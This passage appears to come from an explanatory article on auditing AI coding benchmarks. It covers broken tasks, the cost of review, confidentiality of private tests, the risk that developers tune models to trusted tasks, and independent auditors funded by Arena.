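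In eight months the best score on those public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the leader must have passed some of them, because sound tasks could account for at most 70 points of its score. Its score on the sound tasks alone could be anywhere from about 72% to 100%. With the missing list of broken tasks, anyone who had the results for each task could calculate the exact figure, and the order of the leading models might change.

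Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported 73.1% on an internal coding test, up from 68.5% for the previous model. It gave no scores for other companies' models and did not explain how it had checked the tasks.

If five engineers each spend half an hour on every task, reviewing 500 tasks takes 1,250 hours, or about eight months of full-time work for one person. Large labs and well-funded operators can afford that, but many academic groups can't. An operator could start with the tasks on which leading models disagree, because these determine the ranking.

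The trail also conflicts with secrecy, because listing a private test's hidden requirements would give away part of its answers. The operator would have to publish only totals, such as the share of faulty tasks, or let an outsider inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement. Artificial Analysis already marks which of its tests are private, so readers at least know which scores they can't check themselves.

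Developers could also exploit a trail, because once an operator names the cleaner tasks, they know which ones readers will trust and can tune their models to those. An operator that audits itself may also be generous about its own mistakes. OpenAI's July review was unusually frank, but OpenAI's only stake in defending SWE-Bench Pro was having recommended it five months earlier.

An outside auditor would be more credible. Arena has funded independent research on evaluation since February 2026, and it could give some of those researchers confidential access to its private tests, removed votes and sampling rates. They would depend on Arena for money, so it would help if Arena promised in advance to publish whatever they found. They could start by checking how the top ten would look if no filter had removed any votes.
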